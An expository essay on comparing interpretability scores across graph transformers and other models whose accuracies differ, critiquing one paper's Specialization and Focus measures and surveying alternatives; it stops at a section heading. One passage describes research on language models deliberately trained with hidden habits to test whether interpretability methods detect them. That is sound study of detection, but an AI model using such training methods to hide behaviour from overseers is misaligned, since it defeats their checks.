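Chakraborty and Minary report no accuracy for the sparse GPS model, which is the version that allows a like-for-like comparison with the other two models on MolHIV. Their GPS figures are the same as those Rampášek and colleagues published in 2022 for dense attention, and a sparse version has to be trained separately.

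The 0.788 score may not hold for sparse GPS. Switching from dense to sparse attention raised DARTS-GT's score on MolHIV from 0.766 to 0.776, but raised the plain transformer's error on Peptides-Struct from 0.254 to 0.268. In GPS, the switch also removes the main reason for having attention. *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) explains that the attention part is there to let nodes with no direct link attend to each other. With sparse attention, both parts of the layer draw only on a node's neighbours.

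The models are closer on Peptides-Struct, where the largest gap is 0.008, or about 3%. This is several times the variation between runs, so it is probably not due to chance, but it could easily reflect how carefully each model was tuned. In *Where Did the Gap Go?* (2023), Tönshoff and colleagues retuned three ordinary message-passing networks, and all three then outperformed GPS on both peptide benchmarks. The simplest of them, GCN, had an error of 0.350 in Rampášek and colleagues' comparison. *GLAudio Listens to the Sound of the Graph* (2024) lists its error after retuning as 0.246, a reduction about 13 times the largest gap between the three transformers.

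The retuned GCN also matches DARTS-GT's accuracy without using attention. It has no heads, so Specialization and Focus cannot be calculated for it. A chemist who used these scores to find the most interpretable model for this task would therefore not consider one of the simplest accurate models available.

### How confidence and accuracy affect Specialization

On MolHIV, which uses cross-entropy loss, removing a head changes the loss less when the model is confident. With the wrong answer's logit fixed at zero, lowering the correct answer's logit from 6 to 5 raises the loss by 0.004, while lowering it from 1 to 0 raises the loss by 0.38, about 90 times as much.

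Matching the models' ROC scores would not solve this problem, because those scores depend only on how a model ranks the molecules. Suppose that model B's logits are always twice model A's, with or without any head removed. The two models then rank the molecules identically. On one molecule, removing a head lowers A's logit from 3 to 2, which raises its loss by 0.078. B's logit falls from 6 to 4, which raises its loss by 0.016. On molecules like this one, B's Specialization would be about a fifth of A's, because B is more confident.

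Differences in confidence could account for much of the variation on MolHIV. DARTS-GT's median Specialization is 28 times that of sparse GPS. When a model is already confident and correct, each one-unit increase in its logit divides the change in loss by about 2.7. If the heads of both models had equal effects on the logits, a logit only 3.3 units higher in sparse GPS would produce the whole gap. For example, sparse GPS might give the correct answer a probability of 0.9998 where DARTS-GT gives 0.993.

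GPS was plausibly more confident, since Rampášek and colleagues observed that it overfitted MolHIV, and overfitted classifiers are often too confident. Taking the median could make the problem worse, because if most test molecules are easy negatives, as is common in drug screening, the median describes molecules that every model classifies with confidence. Chakraborty and Minary don't report the models' logits or average losses, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from confidence.

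Peptides-Struct uses absolute error, which does not involve confidence, but Specialization still depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose removing one head raises a prediction by 0.2 and removing another lowers it by 0.2. If the original prediction was exactly right, both removals increase the error by 0.2. The head deviations are equal, so a model with only these two heads has a Specialization of zero. If the original prediction was 0.5 too high, the deviations are 0.2 and −0.2, and Specialization is 0.2. The less accurate model appears more specialised even though its heads have the same effects on the prediction.

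The plain transformer has both the largest error on Peptides-Struct and the highest Specialization, which fits this example. But its Specialization is 25% higher than DARTS-GT's, and a 3% difference in error is probably too small to explain that gap.

The number of heads may matter more, since idle heads lower the score. If DARTS-GT and GPS each had only one important head, and those two heads were equally important, DARTS-GT would score 37% higher because it has 8 heads instead of 16. Its actual lead over GPS on Peptides-Struct is only 16%. The number of heads does not explain why the plain transformer scores higher than DARTS-GT, since the plain transformer has more heads.

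### How a parallel path can hide the heads

GPS has the lowest Specialization on both datasets, perhaps partly because message passing continues in the same layer when an experimenter silences a head. In DARTS-GT, the output of the message-passing operator reaches the next layer only through the heads, so silencing a head also removes some of that output. DARTS-GT has an optional path that bypasses the heads, but Chakraborty and Minary did not use it on these two datasets.

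A parallel path can make a head look unimportant by supplying the same information, so that the model loses little when the head is removed. It can also make a head look unimportant when the head's contribution is unique. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 1 without message passing, all of it from one head. Removing that head lowers the logit from 1 to 0. If message passing adds 5, removing the head lowers the logit from 6 to 5. The logit falls by 1 in both cases, but the head's deviation is about 90 times smaller in the second.

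Rampášek and colleagues tested how much each part of GPS matters by training versions without it. On ZINC, another set of molecules, the error was 0.070 with or without attention, but rose to 0.217 without message passing. They had expected attention to make no difference there, because the predicted property depends only on counts of small local structures. On Peptides-Func, which uses the same peptides as Peptides-Struct, attention mattered more than message passing. Average precision, where higher is better, was 0.654 for the full model, 0.633 without message passing and 0.616 without attention.

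These results come from retrained models, so they are only indirect evidence about the heads in a finished network, but they fit the pattern in Specialization. On Peptides-Struct, GPS's Specialization score is 86% of DARTS-GT's, but on MolHIV the sparse version's score is less than 4% of DARTS-GT's. Message passing may contribute most of the performance on MolHIV and much less on the peptides, although Rampášek and colleagues did not run the same test on MolHIV.

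This possibility undermines the four-way reading of sparse GPS, which has the lowest Specialization and the highest Focus on MolHIV. Under that reading, its important nodes are clear but its heads' roles are not. However, its heads may score alike because none of them matters much. On the 17-node molecule discussed earlier, removing the most important head raised the loss by only 0.0003. If the prediction depends mainly on message passing, the nodes the heads agree on may have little effect on it, and neither score measures which nodes message passing uses.

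### Focus compared with chance

All three models use dense attention on Peptides-Struct, so random sets of nodes give a reasonable chance level, which is 0.054 for a graph of average size. The last column of the table converts each score into the number of top nodes that a typical pair of heads would share.

| Model | Median Focus | Corrected for chance | Shared nodes out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
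| Random sets | 0.054 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Plain | 0.067 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| GPS | 0.085 | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| DARTS-GT | 0.129 | 0.08 | 3.4 |

The correction does not change the order of the models, but it increases DARTS-GT's Focus from about twice that of the plain transformer to about six times. Even in DARTS-GT, though, two important heads typically share only three or four of their top 15 nodes. Calling this high Focus in the sense of the four-way reading would be misleading, because the heads mostly favour different parts of the peptide.

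(It is not clear whether the medians use the default of five heads or the smaller numbers in the single-graph examples, but the average chance level is the same either way.)

DARTS-GT's lead may also come partly from having fewer layers. Heads in the same layer compute their attention from the same node vectors, so they are likely to agree more than heads in different layers. Two heads picked at random come from the same layer 43% of the time in DARTS-GT, which has two layers, but 20% of the time in GPS, which has four. Calculating Focus separately for same-layer and different-layer pairs would show whether the number of layers contributes to the lead.

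On MolHIV, the three sparse models have similar scores, from 0.533 to 0.573, as we would expect if the graphs' links largely determined which nodes rank highest. Chakraborty and Minary do not report a baseline that takes the links into account.

The gap between GPS's Focus scores with sparse and dense attention is more than ten times the largest difference among the three sparse models, so anyone comparing Focus across published models needs to check the type of attention first.

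### How well the results support the claim

The results are less consistent than the abstract suggests. DARTS-GT has the highest Specialization on MolHIV, but sparse GPS has a higher Focus. On Peptides-Struct, DARTS-GT has the highest Focus, but the plain transformer has a higher Specialization. When only models with the same type of attention are compared, DARTS-GT leads on both scores in two of the four pairwise comparisons, against the plain transformer on MolHIV and against GPS on Peptides-Struct.

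In the body of the paper, Chakraborty and Minary describe the results more cautiously, saying that DARTS-GT is best on one score and second-best on the other, which puts it in the middle of the three designs on that score. They call the two datasets initial evidence and acknowledge that the trends may not hold on other benchmarks and that the scores vary considerably between graphs.

Two of the paper's examples show that individual molecules can reverse the ranking given by the medians. On the 17-node molecule, the plain transformer's Specialization was about a third of sparse GPS's, although its median on MolHIV is 14 times as high. On the 209-node peptide, DARTS-GT's Focus was 0.059, slightly below the plain transformer's 0.064, although its median is almost twice as high. A user can therefore infer little from a higher median about how easy the prediction for a particular molecule will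 be to interpret.

The scores may also vary between training runs. Chakraborty and Minary report using three runs for a group of experiments that includes this one, but they give only a single value for each score. Without the spread between runs, it is hard to tell whether a small difference, such as 0.044 against 0.038 in Specialization, is meaningful. The difference in Focus on Peptides-Struct is the best evidence in DARTS-GT's favour, because it is fairly large and the models have similar accuracy.

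The abstract also concludes that graph transformers "need not choose between performance and interpretability". The Peptides-Struct results are compatible with this, since DARTS-GT has both the lowest error and the highest Focus. The MolHIV results give it little support. Dense GPS is the most accurate of the models with a known accuracy, but DARTS-GT has far higher Specialization, so if the scores did measure interpretability, a user would have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

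Finally, the abstract attributes the advantage to *heterogeneous* architectures, meaning those that use different operators in different layers, but the experiments do not isolate this feature. The Peptides-Struct and Peptides-Func models have only two layers each, so each can use at most two operators. On Peptides-Func, GatedGCN made up 87.5% of the operators chosen over four searches, so three of the four searches chose it for both layers and produced architectures that were not heterogeneous.

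Chakraborty and Minary trained versions of DARTS-GT with the same operator in every layer on three other datasets, but compared only the models' accuracy. On Peptides-Func, the GatedGCN version scored 0.672, almost the same as the 0.673 they report for the searched architectures. Calculating Specialization and Focus for uniform and mixed versions with the same number of layers would test whether mixing operators affects these two measures.

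## Ways to compare models whose accuracies differ

Different architectures rarely reach the same accuracy on their own, and the three that Chakraborty and Minary compared on MolHIV did not. Researchers can handle the difference in several ways, and these may lead to opposite conclusions about the same two models.

Suppose we measure the interpretability of models A and B at several points during training, using a score from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

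| Accuracy | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 88% | 0.50 (training ends) | 0.46 |
| 91% | not reached | 0.52 (training ends) |

Among finished models, B leads 0.52 to 0.50. At 88% accuracy, A leads 0.50 to 0.46, and A also leads at 84%. Both models' scores rise with accuracy, and B's accuracy rises further. B's score rose by 0.06 between 88% and 91% accuracy, three times its final lead over A.

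A chemist choosing between the two should compare the finished models and pick B, which is better on both accuracy and interpretability. A researcher who wants to know whether A's design makes a network easier to interpret, apart from any effect of accuracy, should compare them at 88%. That comparison is of little use to the chemist, who would finish training B rather than use it at 88%, and who could use A if 88% were enough, since A scores higher on interpretability at that accuracy. The models can't be matched at 91% because A never reaches it.

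B at 88% may also be a poor guide to B's design. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* cites experiments in which new specialised heads appear in distinct stages of training, often with sharp changes in loss. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found that heads specialised in grammatical relations emerged in BERT as the training set grew. In their simplified, exactly solvable model, specialisation set in abruptly at certain amounts of data, sometimes after a phase in which the heads differed from one another but not in any informative way. A model stopped early, or trained on less data, may therefore lack whole groups of specialised heads that the finished model has.

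### Five procedures

| Procedure | What it holds equal | What it can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Give every model the same number of parameters or the same computing budget | Resources | Accuracy can still differ, and another kind of budget can give another result |
| Choose sizes or stopping points that give equal loss on held-out data | Average performance | One model may be half-trained or unusually small |
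| Use only inputs that every model gets right | Correctness on each input | The hard inputs disappear |
| Adjust the scores for accuracy by regression | Accuracy, if the assumed relationship is right | It needs many models and can extrapolate beyond the data |
| Report the score at every accuracy each design can reach | Nothing, so readers can choose their own comparison | There may be no single winner |

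Comparing models at *equal budgets* suits someone who wants the best model that fits limited memory or computing time. The models can still differ in accuracy, partly because an equal budget does not ensure that they are equally well tuned. The peptide benchmarks limit every model to 500,000 parameters, and GCN, a simple network, stayed within that limit when retuning cut its error by 30%. According to *Where Did the Gap Go?*, GCN had originally done worse on Peptides-Struct almost entirely because its final prediction stage had one layer instead of two.

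The result also depends on which budget is held equal. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) shows that the ranking of models can reverse depending on whether they are compared by parameter count, number of arithmetic operations or speed. Graph transformers with dense and sparse attention can have the same parameters, but the dense heads compute far more attention weights.

*Equal held-out loss* is a better target than equal accuracy for any score built on head deviations, because cross-entropy loss also reflects confidence. Matching loss usually requires shrinking the stronger model or stopping its training early, and both can change its internals. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger language models had more useful internal representations than smaller ones with the same loss. Simple classifiers trained on the larger models' representations did better by 6.9%, 4.5% and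 2.0% on three kinds of artificial text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models of the same family and size that differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Some models with similar loss performed differently on later tasks, and sometimes the model with the lower loss did worse.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a design without attention. When the two had the same training data and similar loss, they performed very similarly on other tasks. This suggests that models with different architectures may behave fairly similarly when their training data and loss match, though they could still work differently inside.

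How precisely two accuracies can be matched also depends on the size of the test set. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, compared two kinds of question put to one language model about the same passages. Accuracy was 94.0% on both, but with 200 passages the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.5 to +4.5 percentage points. A difference as large as the gap between A and B could go undetected with an interval that wide. The two kinds of question also had different chance levels, because one was yes-or-no and the other had four options. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, accuracy was 0.88 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.92 on the four-option ones. Chance levels matter here only when the tasks differ, but imprecision affects any comparison on a small test set.

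*Restricting the comparison to inputs that all models get right* suits the narrow question of which model's reasons are easier to locate when, for example, both correctly flag a molecule as toxic. If the finished model A is right on 88% of inputs and the finished model B on 91%, both are right on somewhere between 79% and 88%. The discarded inputs are mostly the hard ones, so the comparison will miss any heads that matter only for unusual molecules.

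The set of shared inputs also depends on which models are compared. Adding a third model with 60% accuracy would cut the set to 60% of the inputs or fewer, and could reverse the ranking of A and B even though neither had changed. Restricting the comparison to shared inputs doesn't equalise the models' confidence either, and regression tasks need a threshold for how close a prediction must be to count as right. It is more informative to report the score separately for inputs that both models get right, those that only A gets right, those that only B gets right, and those that neither gets right.

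### Adjusting for accuracy statistically

A regression can estimate how much of a difference in scores is associated with accuracy. In the simplest version, the score rises by the same amount per percentage point of accuracy in both designs, so the gap between them is constant. Fitting this to the five invented measurements gives a slope of 0.021 per point and puts A ahead by 0.032. Without the adjustment, the average scores are almost the same (0.450 for A and 0.453 for B). The actual gap grows from 0.02 at 84% accuracy to 0.04 at 88%, which a constant gap cannot represent. Measurements from a single training run are also not independent, so ordinary error bars would make the result look too certain.

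The method fails with only the two finished models, because one measurement per design is not enough to separate the effect of the design from the effect of accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy when studying whether language models give better grades to models similar to themselves. Nine models graded the answers of others, and the correlation between similarity and grade averaged 0.84. But the graders were fairly capable, so models similar to them also tended to be more accurate and to deserve better grades. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes from each variable whatever a straight-line relationship with accuracy predicts, then correlates what is left. The results ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine graders, so accuracy explained only part of the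 pattern.

They could do this because they had dozens of models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared only six vision transformers. It tested how well people could predict where in a new image a given feature of the model would respond, on a scale where 50 is chance. This score's correlation with image classification accuracy was −0.48, which was not significant, and the paper concluded that interpretability and performance are largely unrelated. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation would have to reach about ±0.8 to be significant, and a moderate trade-off could easily go undetected.

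The direct comparisons are more convincing. DINOv2 and SigLIP matched CLIP's accuracy but scored 71.0 and 71.4, against CLIP's 79.7. A conventionally trained model of the same size as all three scored 86. Matching models on accuracy and matching them on size are different tests, and the scores differed widely in both.

Colin and colleagues also showed that a score's chance level can differ between models. In an older test, people chose which of two images would activate a unit, after seeing examples of images that activated it strongly or weakly. When the researchers replaced the strong examples with uninformative ones, people were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, instead of the 50% expected from guessing. The published scores were 83% and 80%, respectively. Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking. But if we also divide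 by the gap between each baseline and 100%, as in the correction for Focus, both models score about 0.57. The ranking depends on the form of the correction, so the old test does not really separate the models.

Adjusting for accuracy is also a problem when the design itself affects accuracy. Suppose a new kind of layer helps the heads find the right atoms, and this raises both accuracy and the score. The adjustment would then subtract part of a benefit that users get.

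### Reporting the whole trade-off

Researchers who design networks automatically often look for the *Pareto front*, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and a second objective. They can summarise the front by its *hypervolume*. With two objectives, each model on the front and a reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area that these rectangles cover together.

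In the invented example, each finished model beats its own earlier versions on both accuracy and score, so each design contributes one rectangle. If the task is yes-or-no and the reference point is a score of 0 at 50% accuracy, the area is 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.19 for A and 0.52 × 0.41 = 0.21 for B. Hypervolume therefore favours B, as does the comparison of finished models. The full table is more useful because it also shows A's lead at 88% accuracy.

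Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, ran an early search of this kind on image classifiers without attention. Their second objective was "introspectability", which measures how differently a network responds to different classes:

1. Run the validation images of one class through the network and average the activations of every layer.
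2. Repeat this for each class, giving one long vector per class.
3. Calculate the cosine distance between every pair of vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.
4. Average the distances.

The search started with random architectures from a space of 15,625, kept those on or near the Pareto front, and combined and altered them to make the next generation. The table compares this search with a search for accuracy alone.

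| Dataset | Search objective | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Best introspectability | Median introspectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 handwritten digits) | Accuracy | 99.1% | 98.8% | 0.353 | 0.255 |
| MNIST | Both | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.390 | 0.258 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| ImageNet-16-120 (120 kinds) | Accuracy | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 |
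| ImageNet-16-120 | Both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 |

Carmichael and colleagues found that searching for both accuracy and introspectability hardly changed the best accuracy, but the most accurate and most introspectable architectures differed. There was a clear trade-off between the two objectives along the Pareto front, and it was sharper on harder tasks. Accurate networks had more convolutional layers, which detect patterns, and introspectable ones had more pooling layers, which average neighbouring values.

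Carmichael and colleagues put the reference point at chance accuracy because some networks had high introspectability but were no more accurate than guessing. They also note that a designer could raise the introspectability score by adding useless layers that the output bypasses, so a trade-off between accuracy and introspectability is not necessarily one between accuracy and human understanding.

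A trade-off curve also needs a score that means the same thing for every design. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared the accuracy of interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not rank their interpretability, because they saw no consistent and objective way to compare it across different kinds of model. One can count the terms in a linear model or the branches of a decision tree, but there is no way to convert one count into the other. Specialization scores have a milder version of this problem because they depend on the number of heads.

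### Equally accurate models can work differently

Models with the same accuracy can reach their answers in different ways. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) studied this effect in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* using the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model of a given type whose expected loss is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model.

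They measured how much each model in the set relies on an input variable:

model reliance = expected loss with the variable scrambled / expected loss with it intact

Suppose a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One model uses only the Celsius column, and scrambling that column raises its loss from 0.1 to 0.3, so its reliance on the column, the ratio of the two losses, is 3. Another, equally accurate model uses only the Fahrenheit column, so its reliance on the Celsius column is 1, meaning none. An analyst with only one of these models would misjudge how important the Celsius column is. Fisher and colleagues therefore report *model class reliance*, the lowest and highest reliance across the whole set of well-performing models, which here runs from 1 or less to at least 3.

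A range can support conclusions that a single model cannot. Fisher and colleagues applied theirs to COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts criminal reoffending. They looked for the most that any model of a flexible type could rely on race and sex while still predicting COMPAS scores fairly well, and concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors in the scores.

The same idea applies to interpretability scores. Suppose that, at 88% accuracy, several training runs of A scored between 0.44 and 0.55 and several runs of B scored between 0.42 and 0.50. A lead of 0.04 between two single runs would then be weak evidence about the designs. Fisher and colleagues left open how to compute the exact range for neural networks, and repeated training finds only some of the accurate models, so the true range could be wider. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points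 out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of accurate models.

For example, El and colleagues compared two variants of dense attention, one with a bonus for nearby nodes and one without. They combined each model's attention into a single table by averaging the heads within each layer and multiplying the tables of successive layers. They then compared the table's strongest entries with the links of the input graph, using an F1 score that is 100 if the two match exactly. For models with two layers of two heads each, the accuracies were close enough to compare the variants on only some of the graphs.

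| Graph | Accuracy with bonus | Accuracy without | Match with links, with bonus | Match without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.75 | 0.77 | 47.1 | 3.0 |
| Wisconsin | 0.78 | 0.81 | 41.1 | 1.5 |
| Cornell | 0.62 | 0.70 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| Chameleon | 0.63 | 0.50 | 34.0 | 0.4 |
| Squirrel | 0.44 | 0.36 | 50.1 | 0.5 |

Accuracy is close on Texas and Wisconsin, but not on the other three graphs. Even the close results are imprecise, because the Texas graph has 183 nodes and only about 55 of them are in the test set, so a difference of 0.02 is about one node. On these two graphs, models of similar accuracy had very different attention. The bonus accounts for some of the difference, but according to the published formula, it makes the weight of a direct neighbour at most 2.7 times that of a distant node with the same score. The trained models preferred neighbours far more strongly than that, so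 most of the difference was probably learned.

Attention alone does not show what a model does with the information it attends to. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) instead intervened on small models they had trained on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right continuation is 3 because 3 followed C earlier. They corrupted the earlier C, which made the answer wrong, then restored the original internal state at one position between the first and second layers. If restoring the state at the 3 corrects the answer, the model has already stored there which letter the 3 follows.

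Among the largest models, this repaired the answer completely in a transformer and in a hybrid design called Based. It had almost no effect in Mamba, where restoring the state at the final C repaired the answer fully. The probability of the right answer was 100% in the transformer, 98.5% in Based and 90.3% in Mamba, so the comparison with Mamba is not strictly matched. The transformer and Based were nearly matched and used the same two steps, but Based carried out the first with a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions, instead of attention. A score computed from attention heads would cover both steps in the transformer but only one in Based.

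This approach requires a hypothesis about what the models might be doing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes estimating whether two models share an interpretation from how similar their internal representations are, without first describing the interpretation.

### Measuring similarity after correcting for accuracy

A cheaper check compares the models' mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right, so the comparison has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. *Error consistency* does this with the same kind of correction as the one for Focus:

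κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The same 91% agreement between two models with 50% accuracy gives a κ of 0.82, because independent models would agree on only 50% of inputs.

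Goel and colleagues extended this measure in two ways. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores confidence. Their version, CAPA, uses the probabilities that the models give to each option of a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its probabilities, averaged over the questions. For questions with m options, expected agreement becomes

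p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The formula for κ stays the same.

Accuracies still need to be matched even when the measure corrects for them. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, stress that κ cannot be high when accuracies differ substantially. The finished models A and B, at 88% and 91% accuracy, can agree on at most 97% of inputs, which limits κ to 0.84. For models at 70% and 95%, the limit is 0.22, so a low κ could reflect only the gap in accuracy. κ is also noisy. With 400 test inputs, its 95% interval can be about 0.2 wide, and Klein and colleagues found that many published differences between vision models were not significant.

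If two models make different mistakes, that is evidence that they work differently. Similar mistakes are weaker evidence that they work alike, because any two models may fail on the same blurred images or wrongly labelled molecules. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so comparing mistakes is less informative for the best models.

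### Matching the training too

How a model learned a behaviour can affect how easy the behaviour is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "model organisms", language models that researchers train to have an odd habit so they can check whether interpretability methods detect it. The habits were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers made 61 models from two small base models, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Most showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference model's.

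They then applied four interpretability methods. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. It showed how much the training method mattered:

| How the model acquired the habit | Habit correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Imitating a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents about the habit | 21.7% |
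| Imitating a model trained on preferences between pairs of answers | 5.6% |

Changing the source of the training data also changed the results, even when the habit and its frequency stayed the same. The order of the data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake habit, which was hard to detect anyway. The ranking of training methods sometimes changed with the habit and the base model, so there is no simple correction for the training method.

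These scores describe how detectable a planted habit is, not how unequal or focused the heads are. But Santiago Toledo and Martínez found with CutMix that attention measures can be just as sensitive to training. Architectures being compared should therefore have the same data and training objective. If one model is a further-trained version of another, the comparison also needs a control with the same amount of extra training without the change under test.

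Giving each architecture the same opportunity for tuning is fairer than copying every setting from one to the other, because a learning rate that suits one may work poorly for the other. *Where Did the Gap Go?* gave both GatedGCN, a message-passing network, and GPS this opportunity on PascalVOC-SP, a set of graphs made from photographs. Tuning the model and rescaling its inputs raised GatedGCN's F1 score from 0.287 to 0.388, above the published 0.375 for GPS. But the same treatment raised GPS to 0.444, so it kept its lead.

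## Two studies that compared models at equal performance

Two studies asked whether *sparse* networks are easier to interpret than ordinary dense ones after accounting for performance. In a sparse network, most of the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. This is different from sparse attention. Both studies measured the size of the models' circuits. A circuit is a set of small parts (called circuit units here) that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on one task, so a smaller circuit gives a person less to study.

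Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found circuits about 16 times smaller in sparse language models than in dense ones. However, Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found slightly larger circuits in sparse vision transformers than in dense ones.

### Language models with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

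They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task they extracted a circuit as follows:

1. Give every circuit unit an on-off switch. A unit can be a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the running total that all the layers share.
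2. Freeze any unit that is switched off at its average activation over the training data.
3. Leave the model's weights alone and train only the switches, to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every unit kept.
4. Keep the smallest set of units that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.
5. Count the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the units in the circuit.

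The main result is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across tasks, which prevents one huge circuit from dominating. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100. Gao and colleagues retuned the pruning settings for every combination of model and task, so settings chosen for one kind of model did not put the other at a disadvantage.

The sparse and dense models have about the same pretraining loss, and their circuits reach the same loss on the tasks. At every target loss tested, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. However, pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of code, so the two models could still differ in how well they perform a particular task.

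Some of the circuits are small enough to follow by hand. The one for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last token.

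Gao and colleagues tested a prediction from their circuit for nested lists. According to the circuit, the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The full model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the model than a low edge count is, but they chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

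They also measured the trade-off between capability and circuit size. For a fixed total number of weights, zeroing more of them shrank the circuits but worsened the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. Longer training lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits, so two models with equal loss might differ in circuit size partly because one trained for longer. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability.

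### A replication and its objections

Drori repeated the comparison in February 2026 with models trained on simple English stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Drori counted units instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only some of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller.

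The main result therefore largely held up, but Drori doubted that the circuits showed what the models were doing. Pruning searches through a huge number of subsets of the model, and some may give the right answers by a method that the full model never uses.

Drori tested this with a nonsense task. The circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", in sentences where the full model would predict "he" or "she". Pruning found about 30 units that gave the required word a probability of around 95%. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 units, so the method does favour real behaviour, but 30 units is still very few for a behaviour the model does not have.

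Pruning also changed the role of some parts of the model, so labelling them from the pruned model would misdescribe the original. In one pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token, because pruning had removed everything that directs its attention. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Elsewhere, a unit that was positive for male names in the full model was negative for female names in the pruned one.

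In the task with two people, pruning produced many circuits that followed a different rule from the full model's. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On such sentences, a model can find the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on average, so it must mostly have used the first person. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, as expected if they used the second rule.

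Normalisation layers help explain how small circuits can do so well. These layers rescale a vector to a standard size, in the simplest version by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose the vector is (1, 7), where the 1 supports the right answer and the 7 comes from unrelated units. The root mean square is 5, so the support shrinks to 0.2. If pruning removes most of the unrelated activity and leaves (1, 1), the root mean square is 1 and the support stays at 1, five times as large as before. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale made the circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation is only part of the problem.

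Gao and colleagues partly anticipated such doubts by showing that switching off a circuit's units in an otherwise intact model badly damages performance on the task, so the units matter. That test cannot show whether the units play the same role in the circuit as in the full model. Drori set removed units to zero because this gave smaller circuits than using averages, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The objections may therefore apply less strongly to the original circuits.

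### Explaining one weight at a time

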